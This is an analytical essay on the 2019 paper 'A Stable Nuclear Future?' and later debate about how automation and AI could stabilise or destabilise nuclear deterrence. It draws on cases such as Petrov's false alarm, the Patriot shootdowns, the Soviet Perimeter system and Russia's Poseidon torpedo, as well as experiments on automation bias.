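# "A Stable Nuclear Future?": Autonomy, AI and the Stability of Nuclear Deterrence

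## The 2019 paper and its strategic argument

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with nuclear weapons. An enemy who believes in that capability has little to gain by attacking first. Strategists use the term first-strike stability for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Counterforce, an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons meant to prevent or limit retaliation, undermines this stability. Nuclear-armed states protect their missiles from such attacks by putting them in submarines and on trucks, where they are hard to find.

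Hidden missiles are no use if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to warn of, decide on, order or prevent nuclear use. The first stage is early warning, in which satellites, radars and their operators detect a possible missile attack. Early warning can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or by missing one that is (a false negative). Computers have long done some of this work. Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* points out that the American system already automates many functions, including launch detection.

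In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green posted a working paper, "A Stable Nuclear Future?", on how further automation and artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the stability of nuclear deterrence. They expected some uses to make nuclear war less likely and others to make it more likely. They could not say what the net effect would be, but they thought the potential risks were large. They predicted that the states least sure of their ability to retaliate would run those risks.

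### Origin and first reception

Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and held a post at Perry World House, the university's centre for global affairs. From 2022 to 2024 he worked at the Pentagon as deputy assistant secretary for emerging capabilities. Scharre was a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Velez-Green had written about Russian strategists' interest in pre-emptive attack. Their paper grew out of a 2018 workshop held by the Stanley Foundation, an American policy foundation. The Carnegie Corporation of New York helped fund the work, as did the Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative, which funds university social science.

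"A Stable Nuclear Future?" appeared during an active debate about AI and nuclear weapons. In May 2019, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2019) published a volume on AI and nuclear risk. In August, Field (2019) reported in *Strangelove redux* that two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, wanted the United States to build an AI "dead hand" with control over nuclear launch. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave leaders too little time to respond.

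The same journalist published the first public notice of the new paper on 20 December 2019 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made dangers. Field (2019), in *As the US, China, and Russia build new nuclear weapons systems*, called the analysis comprehensive and quoted Scharre as saying it aimed to understand "both the potentially stabilizing and destabilizing effects" of automation. The Jerusalem Post picked up the Bulletin's story but kept little of that balance in *Nuke scientists warn AI control could lead to Terminator-style nuke war*. On 18 March 2020, Horowitz briefed a more consequential audience, the academic alliance of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The slides are preserved as Horowitz (2020), *A Stable Nuclear Future*.

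The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, also cited the paper when arguing that keeping a "human in the loop", so that a system cannot act until a person approves, may fail in practice. The institute thought people were unlikely to contradict a machine that reports an attack, even if the report is wrong. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had been more careful. They wrote that a human in the loop is no panacea, but their best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that his computer's attack warning was false.

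### What counts as automation, and where it enters

Little of "A Stable Nuclear Future?" concerns machine learning. The paper mostly uses "autonomous systems" to mean rule-based automation, which is software that carries out instructions people wrote in advance, such as an alarm that sounds when a satellite registers a flash. In 2019 the paper judged machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from data, too immature for nuclear operations for two reasons. Machine learning systems are brittle, meaning they perform well in familiar conditions but fail suddenly outside them. They also have no record of nuclear surprise attacks from which to learn what the run-up to one looks like, so at best they could report that something is out of the ordinary.

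Horowitz has since become a little less concerned about the data. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he observed that human watch officers learn from the same simulated data, and that a missile launch is a fairly discrete event for an algorithm to detect. This is compatible with the earlier objection, because simulation helps much less with predicting a launch than with detecting one. Detection depends largely on heat, light and trajectory, while predicting a launch from troop movements and radio traffic means guessing at an adversary's intentions, possibly before its leaders have decided.

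A state can buy a sound system and still use it badly, because people can make two opposite errors when relying on machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. The trust gap is a refusal to rely on a machine that performs better than people do.

The paper traces three channels from automation to nuclear risk. The first is early warning and command, where automation has many good uses. Software can sort warning data faster than operators can and help them tell real threats from false cues. Long-endurance drones can stand in for lost satellites, and networks can repair themselves after jamming or physical attack, so that orders arrive quickly and uncorrupted. Automation can also defend command systems against hackers and make accidental or unauthorised launches harder. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence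 and Nuclear Stability*, still put better warning and more resilient second-strike forces among the main benefits. But while fewer steps between warning and launch give leaders more time to think, they also leave fewer points at which somebody can stop a mistake.

A government might also want automation so that it can deter attacks by announcing that any attack will trigger retaliation automatically. But other governments cannot see the software, so they cannot confirm that the threat is real. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" illustrates the problem with the strategist Herman Kahn's game of chicken, in which a driver wins by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Like a driver who removes the wheel but cannot show the other driver, a state that automates its retaliation but cannot prove it loses flexibility without strengthening deterrence.

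Autonomy could also affect deterrence through uncrewed delivery platforms, such as bombers, submarines and other craft that carry nuclear weapons. Their main appeal is that they can stay out longer than crewed craft. B-2 crews had flown missions of at most 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80. Longer flights help protect bombers because a bomber in the air is safe from an attack on its base. But unlike a missile, a patrolling craft sets out before anyone has decided to use its weapon. Its owner then depends on a radio link and onboard software to keep control, and either can malfunction or be hacked. The closest thing to a real example is Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear torpedo.

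The last channel is conventional war fought with autonomous weapons and AI-assisted surveillance, which seems to worry Horowitz most. On his closing slide for Strategic Command, he assigned "some risk" to automation in early warning and a "potentially large risk" to conventional uses of autonomy in a crisis. Public discussion tends to focus on machines with launch authority, so this ordering is easy to miss.

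### Insecure arsenals and the appetite for risk

The central prediction follows from the different consequences of missed attacks and false alarms. Automation offers speed and endurance but brings some risk of accidents. A state confident in its second strike has little use for the speed. If its sensors miss an attack, its surviving submarines can still retaliate, whereas a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war by mistake. Such a state should tune its warning systems against false alarms and keep people in charge of them. A state which fears that a surprise attack could destroy its missiles, or kill its leaders before anyone gives an order, may be unable to retaliate at all if its sensors miss the attack. It therefore has a reason to tolerate more false alarms and more automation in return for a quicker response.

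Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green name four forms this could take: automating early warning to react faster, fielding uncrewed nuclear platforms that can stay out longer, automating new parts of target selection, and shifting towards more automated launch postures. They do not expect all four to arrive together. They draw on the analyst Lora Saalman for a partial example, which contrasts China with the United States. American officials worry most about false positives. Chinese officials worry more about false negatives because they doubt their own early warning and are impressed by American strike weapons, and this is partly why China is investing in AI decision aids.

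Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, restates the prediction for modern AI. The more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways, other things being equal. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. He adds that Russia has a further reason because it is weaker than the United States in conventional arms, so it may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. A military that truly fears decapitation, the loss of its leadership to a sudden strike, might in theory automate its early warning completely, but he thinks this is less likely in practice because militaries increasingly understand how algorithms fail. He says that whether the general pattern holds is an empirical question.

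The prediction may not distinguish much between nuclear powers, a problem Horowitz himself raised in the Texas National Security Review interview. Perhaps only the United States has a reliable second strike, and Russia and China have worried for decades about an American decapitating attack. If conventional weapons guided by AI become good enough, every nuclear power except the United States, and perhaps its allies Britain and France, might feel the same temptation. It is also awkward for the theory that the most conspicuous call for a dead hand in 2019 came from Americans, although Lowther and McGiffin were commentators and did not speak for the government.

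Leaders also have a strong motive not to delegate, because they like control and want to keep a way out of a crisis. Horowitz takes this point from the political scientist Dan Reiter, and thinks this motive has so far outweighed the temptation to delegate. He also concedes that his whole approach might be wrong, because many small uses of AI, each good but imperfect, could interact to produce a danger that no single decision by an insecure state explains. He finds that risk hard to state, let alone measure.

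Horowitz also makes a claim about autocracies that does not depend on how secure their arsenals are. Autocrats distrust their own people and often their own soldiers. Pilots in a fighter squadron might turn their weapons on the regime, whereas a few loyalists can run uncrewed aircraft from a command post that the ruler controls. Likewise, if a nuclear launch requires fewer people, fewer can disobey the order. Autocracies may therefore accept uses of AI in nuclear forces that democracies would refuse. Horowitz admits that the same wish to centralise control could make an autocrat wary of handing power to a machine, at least at first.

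The idea had already appeared in March 2020, on a slide where Horowitz gave reasons why North Korea "in theory, should have greater interest in autonomy of all kinds": it is a newer nuclear power with weak conventional forces, it fears decapitation, and its regime is repressive. All of these are reasons to automate, so if North Korea does, the insecurity argument and the regime argument will both look right, and nobody will be able to tell which one explains the decision. A secure autocracy or an insecure democracy would be a better test, because only one of the two arguments would apply.

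### War at machine speed

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, spoke of algorithms pushing combat to "machine speed". If one side's weapons and planning run on software that reacts faster than people, the gains are tactical at first, such as an aircraft that evades air defences a little sooner. Over a campaign, these gains add up to a faster war. A nuclear-armed opponent must then consider that it could lose the conventional fight, or its leaders and communications, before it understands what is happening.

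Fear of losing quickly pushes that opponent towards some of the worst practices of the Cold War. It may adopt launch on warning, which means firing once sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. It may delegate launch authority to field commanders in advance, so that killing the leadership does not prevent retaliation. It may raise its alert level, automate more of the launch process, or plan to strike first. Sullivan reports in *NTI Seminar* that Horowitz suggested leaders might even automate their first-strike capability. Most of these measures still leave the decision to a person, but one who must decide sooner and with less information, or who holds a lower rank. A secure second strike should relieve much of the pressure, because the speed of an attack matters less if retaliation is certain. Horowitz therefore expects the effect to be greatest on states with weak arsenals.

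Autonomous weapons could also escalate a war without either side intending it. Accidental escalation happens when a state takes an escalatory action it did not intend, as when a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not realize it is crossing an adversary's red line, as when it attacks a regional command post without knowing that the post also serves nuclear forces. The paper also raises the possibility that a third country could hack one side's autonomous weapon and use it to widen the war.

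The counterargument is that automation gives leaders more time. Military sensors already produce more data than analysts can read, and the Pentagon's Project Maven first used AI to help them review drone video. A leader with current information about the enemy's forces has less need to assume the worst, and an enemy that knows it is being watched has less reason to attempt a surprise attack. Horowitz argues that if an algorithm recognises a launch sooner, decision-makers gain minutes to reason slowly instead of reacting. He adds that nuclear war plans already assume the conventional war has gone badly, so even a rapid conventional defeat need not break deterrence. This argument is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems.

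The two effects can occur together, since a leader gains time from faster warning and loses it to a faster enemy. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the balance may depend on whether both sides automate, because some automation could be beneficial when one side has it and harmful when both do. A few extra minutes of warning are worth less if the opponent's weapons arrive that much sooner.

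### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and surveillance were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, with robotics and AI allowing an attacker to track an adversary's weapons in real time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green objected that this assumes an attacker whose sensors and data all work, with no enemy interference. That assumption fits a surprise attack in peacetime better than one that grows out of a conventional war, when the defender is already jamming, hiding and setting out decoys. They also doubted that satellite passes over roads at 24-minute intervals, even with drones watching from a distance, would keep track of mobile launchers that were trying not to be seen. Even after finding a launcher, the attacker must deliver a weapon before the launcher fires or moves, and must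 do so for all the launchers at once.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why destroying every launcher is so demanding. Suppose a state has 10 launchers and an attack destroys each with an independent probability of 0.95. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the chance that at least one survives is about 40%. To reduce that to roughly 10%, the attacker needs a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher. If the strikes instead succeed or fail together, because they all rely on the same data link, destroying all ten becomes more likely, but a failure may leave most of the force intact. A single surviving missile can destroy a city, and the three authors think even a low probability of that could be enough to deter an attack.

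They are even more sceptical about the threat to submarines. Some analysts expected swarms of cheap sea drones to make the ocean "transparent". To sink a missile submarine, a navy must detect it, identify it, locate it precisely and keep tracking it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. To disarm a rival, it would have to do this to every submarine at nearly the same time. Small drones carry small sensors with short range, so covering even a modest stretch of sea takes a great many of them. Their batteries run down, and the gliders that can stay out longest are too slow to follow a submarine. Signals travel poorly under water, and relays on the surface or in the air can be jammed. Narrow straits would be easier to watch, but only British and Chinese submarines have to pass through any to reach their main targets, and China can cover the same targets with mobile missiles on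 land.

A government that thinks its deterrent is becoming vulnerable may still raise alert levels, delegate launch authority or adopt dangerous automation, even if the weapon it fears does not work. The pace of technical change makes such mistakes easier to make.

Others have rated the physical threat higher. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) saw "a growing ability" to attack mobile deterrent forces. In the same 2026 roundtable as Horowitz's article, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that sensors, AI processing and precise weapons may put mobile second-strike forces at risk, though adversaries may use the same technologies to restore the balance. Govind Pimpale dissents most sharply. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) accepts that a disarming strike has been nearly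 impossible but argues that a large enough lead in AI could change that. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*, Pimpale argues that AI would do this through research and development, by helping a state design and field better means of finding submarines and launchers, along with more precise guidance and missile defences.

This challenges the 2019 argument at its weakest point. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green treated AI mainly as a faster way to process sensor data, and most of the obstacles they described lie outside data processing, in batteries, communications and the behaviour of seawater. If AI speeds up engineering in general, some of those obstacles may shrink too. Horowitz accepts that the risk to second-strike forces grows if AI and the related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. Pimpale still has to show that the engineering would produce a system reliable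 enough to trust on its first real use, against defenders who also have AI.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are closer to the 2019 position. They had written on the question for Foreign Affairs, and discussed it in November 2025 with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. Rodriguez, their interviewer, summarised three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the command network so that no order goes out, or build defences that stop whatever survives. The 2019 paper examines the first at length and gives the other two barely a sentence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably will not end deterrence, but they warn that it could still bring arms races, riskier postures and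 dangerously short response times.

The disagreement matters most in practice for China. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On* judges that Chinese missile submarines are probably not survivable, because they are far noisier than American or Russian boats and in a crisis would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. If so, China's deterrent must depend mostly on its land-based mobile missiles. If Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI can track those too, they will have the motive for risky automation that the 2019 paper describes, even if the tracking would fail.

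## Past incidents and existing weapons

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green base much of their argument on a few cases, the best documented of which did not involve nuclear weapons. Most of the cases date from the Cold War and none is known to involve machine learning, so they are more useful for understanding how people trust and use machines than for understanding modern AI.

### The Patriot shootdowns

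Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar and software detect and classify incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green stress that people had the final say over firing in both incidents and still followed the machine. They cite Army researchers who found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. Requiring operators' approval is not a safeguard if they defer to the system without using their own judgment.

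An official inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, supports much of this. It called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to check each target. But in Iraq, crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged, even very rare errors could kill friendly pilots.

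The board gave at least as much weight to other failures. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Communications were so patchy that a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. The board also warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. In the Tornado's case, US Central Command blamed a failure in the aircraft's identification transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command also found that the battery crew had followed existing procedures. When a crew follows procedures and has little other information, poor equipment rather than bias may explain its mistakes.

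However, some crews had reason to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries, told CBS News that the computers showed ballistic missiles that did not exist and labelled American aircraft as missiles. Automation bias therefore remains a plausible contributing cause. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" goes further, reporting that Army investigators found it was a factor in the shootdowns and pervasive among Patriot crews. Much of the paper's evidence about the crews' culture comes from one source, the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley. Hawley (2017) thanks Scharre for help with *Patriot Wars*, so the board's separate finding about training is valuable corroboration.

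How much control the operators had is less certain. According to *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, from the newsletter Trench Art, commanders later barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. If so, some crews could previously let the system fire without approving each shot. An operator who has only seconds to stop a launch has much less control than one who must authorize it.

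The Army had trusted Patriot too much, but the shootdowns also led to the opposite error. After the second one, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the month-long invasion, according to CNAS (2026), Scharre's think tank.

### Petrov's false alarm

In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer responsible for alerting the leadership, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. According to Depp and Scharre, he doubted the warning because five missiles were suspiciously few for an American attack and the early warning radars had not picked them up.

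A calculation shows why doubt was reasonable even before those clues. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 when there is no attack. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

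Over 100,000 days, in other words, the system would report roughly one real attack and about 100 false ones. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Daily chance of attack | Daily false-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |

With these error rates, Petrov's even odds would make sense only if, before the alarm, he had thought an attack about a hundred times likelier than in the first row. That is not absurd for a tense year, since a crisis makes the same alarm more believable even though the sensor is no more accurate. The clues then lower the odds of an attack. If radar would confirm nearly every real attack, a lack of confirmation lowers them sharply, although ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it has climbed above the horizon.

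Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green draw a design lesson from the fact that the satellite had detected a flash and "missile strike" was an interpretation. A screen reading "flash" would have made it clearer to Petrov that he still had to work out the cause. The computer's confidence level could mislead in the same way, because it can be almost certain that a flash occurred while an attack remains very unlikely. Depp and Scharre apply the idea to AI that monitors missile sites, which should report "fueling" and leave an analyst to decide whether a launch is coming. Patriot's screens took the riskier approach and, according to MIT Technology Review, displayed the computers' conclusions as icons.

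Plainer labels take the officer longer to interpret, which is a drawback in a real attack, when there may be little time. The 2019 paper does not test whether "flash" would have changed anyone's decision, and Petrov was not swayed by the more alarming words.

The incident is also weaker evidence of a narrow escape than its fame suggests. Petrov could not launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to retaliate, and nobody can know what they would have done. The paper takes its details of the night from press articles published 16 and 30 years later, which rely on Petrov's recollections. Even so, the case supports the modest conclusion that a person could question why an enemy would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, which the software was unable to do.

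### VRYAN and the missing data

The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It tracked the balance of forces between the two superpowers and was supposed to tell Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive military superiority. This was harder than the task of Petrov's computer, which had to recognise a launch.

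Since the late 1970s those leaders had increasingly believed that Washington was seeking such superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted this belief, and the program turned the reports into assessments that seemed to confirm it. As the leaders grew more frightened, they had more reason to look for the same kind of evidence. Many of them had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust numbers than arguments. Their fears peaked in 1983 during Able Archer, an annual NATO command exercise, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

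Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green take this account from a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board. They infer that a decision aid can amplify its users' fears while appearing to check them. This is plausible, but their account does not separate the program's effect from other causes. The fear predated the program, the bias came from people, and the same reports might have alarmed the Kremlin just as much on paper. A computer could make the reports seem more objective, and Horowitz and his coauthors expect that danger to grow if leaders assume that AI cannot be biased.

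VRYAN's deeper problem, which better reporting would not have solved, was a lack of examples, since no country has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival. This hampers rule-based software as well as machine learning, because the analysts who write the rules have to guess at the warning signs.

Even visible preparations are ambiguous, because a country preparing a first strike may look much like one preparing to retaliate against a strike it fears. Suppose each of two rivals has a program that treats the other's precautions as a sign of attack. When one side raises its alert level, the other side's program reports a greater danger, and that side raises its alert level too. Both programs have then helped produce the evidence that seems to confirm their warnings.

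Software can still search for known warning signs, much as antivirus programs search for known malicious code. It can also flag unusual activity that no analyst thought to describe, but this helps less in a crisis, when almost everything is unusual.

A good peacetime record also cannot show that such a system works. A program that printed "no attack" every morning would have been right every day of the nuclear age except two in August 1945. Leaders might trust a more elaborate program on the same weak evidence, then rely on it in a nuclear crisis, where nobody has tested it.

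### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

A "dead hand" is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if a surprise attack has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet version, Perimeter, reportedly worked as follows. Officials would switch it on in a crisis. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then detect any nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. After a detection, the system would check for communications with the General Staff, the military high command, and wait for an order to halt. If no order came within a set period, reportedly between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They would fire rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to missiles in their silos.

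Former Soviet officials disagreed about how much of this existed. In interviews between 1990 and 1993, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had investigated a dead hand, and perhaps developed one, but never put it into operation. Varfolomei Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev described a working system but left its degree of automation unclear. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note that the denials may refer to a fully automatic version. If so, all four men could be right, since the Soviet Union could have considered a fully automatic system but fielded one that kept people involved. According to Depp and Scharre, senior Russian officials called Perimeter "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

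Later writing has sometimes left out this uncertainty. The abstract of *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) states that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system. The paper defines automated nuclear use as a launch without further human intervention, but in its description of Perimeter, the final step is left to an official in a bunker. According to the available testimony, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to people.

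The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter enemies who did not know about it. Former officers said it was instead meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel pressure to fire before the missiles and the chain of command are destroyed. If retaliation is assured, the leader can wait. Perimeter could therefore have made Soviet leaders less likely to respond to a false alarm, so it is not simply an example of the dangers of automation.

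The same design creates a different risk if one nuclear weapon explodes by accident near Moscow while the system is on. The explosion could set off the sensors and cut the link to the General Staff at the same moment, so two safeguards that look independent would fail together. A relatively junior officer would then make the final decision, knowing only that there has been a nuclear explosion and that headquarters is not responding. Unlike Petrov, who could compare his warning with the radars, an officer in Perimeter's bunker might have no other source to check.

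The United States also worried about decapitation but relied more on people. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. From 1968, an American network could keep transmitting launch messages if the command centres were destroyed, but only after a person had started the process.

Against that background, Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American dead hand in 2019, citing the short warning time that new missiles allow. That same year Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly stressed the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre later responded to the proposal, arguing that the United States should meet new threats by strengthening its ability to retaliate and should formally renounce dead hands. They also cite a precedent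 from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision" in the use of strategic missile defences.

Their answer is persuasive about weapons, because the United States already has submarines that an attacker would struggle to find. But Lowther and McGiffin were worried about decision time, and more missiles would not give a president longer to decide. To address that worry, Washington would need leaders and communications that can survive an attack, so that nobody has to decide before the first warheads land. A dead hand would then add very little. Without such leaders and communications, officers with delegated authority could do the same job as a dead hand without an algorithm, though delegation has its own dangers.

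### Poseidon and nuclear-armed drones

Perimeter automated part of the process leading to a launch decision. An uncrewed bomber or submarine would raise the question of who controls its weapons before anyone has decided to launch them. A government might send the bomber or submarine on patrol as a signal, or to bring it closer to possible targets.

A government that put a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed aircraft would lose physical control of the weapon. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite the American RQ-170 stealth drone that Iran obtained in 2011. Depp and Scharre cite a small Army drone that flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost contact. Neither drone carried nuclear weapons, and a nuclear drone would presumably have better safeguards. But the usual safeguard, an instruction to fly home if the link fails, depends on the same onboard software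 that may have malfunctioned.

Hacking is a related problem because an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to disconnect a compromised system by hand, as a crew could. Cutting the radio link closes one route for an intruder, but it also prevents the owner from recalling the aircraft, and malicious code could still get in through maintenance equipment on the ground.

American officers have shown little enthusiasm for uncrewed nuclear bombers. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he expected the new B-21 bomber to carry a crew, particularly given its nuclear role. Depp and Scharre wrote in 2024 that this preference was still not official policy, and that the B-21 would eventually be able to fly some missions without a crew. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

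Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo designed to cross an ocean, is much closer to service. President Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in 2018, presenting it as an answer to American missile defences. The main concern in the 2019 paper is how long it would take to arrive. At a reported top speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait (between Greenland and Iceland), 57 hours from the Barents Sea, and 10.5 hours from near Bermuda. These times assume the distances are in nautical miles. If they are in ordinary miles, the times fall to roughly 36, 50 and 9 hours.

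Either way, two governments could agree to stop a war while a nuclear weapon was still on its way to an American city. A recall order might help, but radio travels badly through seawater, and an enemy might exploit a channel that accepts such an order. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" acknowledges that this danger comes more from the weapon's slowness than from its automation.

There is little evidence that Russia's Poseidon torpedo depends on AI. A Russian report suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected it to use simple navigation and take a fairly direct route, because simple systems are more reliable. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" found no evidence that the weapon can choose its own targets. The paper also argues that Poseidon would add only marginally to Russia's deterrent, since a torpedo cannot reach inland missile fields or command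 bunkers.

Poseidon has advanced slowly since then. In late October 2025 Putin announced a successful test in which a submarine released the weapon and its reactor ran "for a certain period of time". *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports, citing Russian military blogs, that the Khabarovsk, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, began sea trials on 17 August 2026. It was due to enter service in 2020. It can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes, each 24 metres long with a claimed range of 10,000 kilometres. The navy plans to base it in the Pacific, so the first boat's most likely targets are on the American west coast rather than in New York.

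According to the Russian state media report *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (Sputnik, 2026), the Khabarovsk, a submarine that carries the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, was about to join the fleet at the end of October 2026. The report also named the older submarine Belgorod as a carrier, but still described combat duty for Poseidon as a goal. Most of the performance claims come from Moscow, and Western analysts quoted in Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026) think Russia probably exaggerates them. Russia also hasn't shown that it would send Poseidon on patrol alone. If the torpedo stays inside a crewed submarine until someone orders an attack, it avoids the worst problem with nuclear drones.

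### A small and selective sample

These cases became famous because something went wrong, nearly went wrong or sounded frightening. Nobody has a matching list of the false alarms that software screened out before an officer saw them. Patriot comes closest to having a record of both failures and successes. The highly automated system killed three airmen, but it also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged its missile defence "a substantial success". Anyone who studied only the shootdowns would misjudge Patriot's overall performance, and most of the successes of nuclear warning systems go unseen.

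The Patriot case is enough to show that trained crews with authority over a weapon may not catch its mistakes. If the testimony about Perimeter is broadly right, at least one government has automated part of its nuclear launch process.

The cases give much weaker support to the prediction that insecure states will take the greatest risks with automation. Perimeter and Poseidon both suit a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate, but both come from Moscow, so they could equally reflect distinctively Soviet and Russian military thinking. Moscow has also long had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. China, Pakistan and North Korea have more reason to doubt that their weapons would survive an attack, yet "A Stable Nuclear Future?" (2019) reports no comparable nuclear system in any of them.

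## Experiments on trust, threats and escalation

Accidents like the Patriot shootdowns show that people can trust a machine too much, but not how often this happens or how the same people would have performed without the machine. Controlled experiments can measure both, although most of the relevant ones studied students, members of the public or volunteers in a game.

### Following the machine

In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event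 six times and gave a false instruction six times.

According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. These are errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, even though their instruments contradicted them. These are errors of commission. In early warning, an error of omission would mean overlooking an attack that the software had missed, and an error of commission would mean reporting an attack that was not happening.

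On average, the students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. People may fail to check a machine even when they say they distrust it.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid prevented about 11 ordinary mistakes per person and added about 6 new ones. It was therefore worth having only if a new mistake did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one (11.18 ÷ 6.18). A false report of a nuclear attack could do vastly more harm than a routine mistake, so an aid that improves a crew's average accuracy could still make war more likely.

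Professional training does not remove the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

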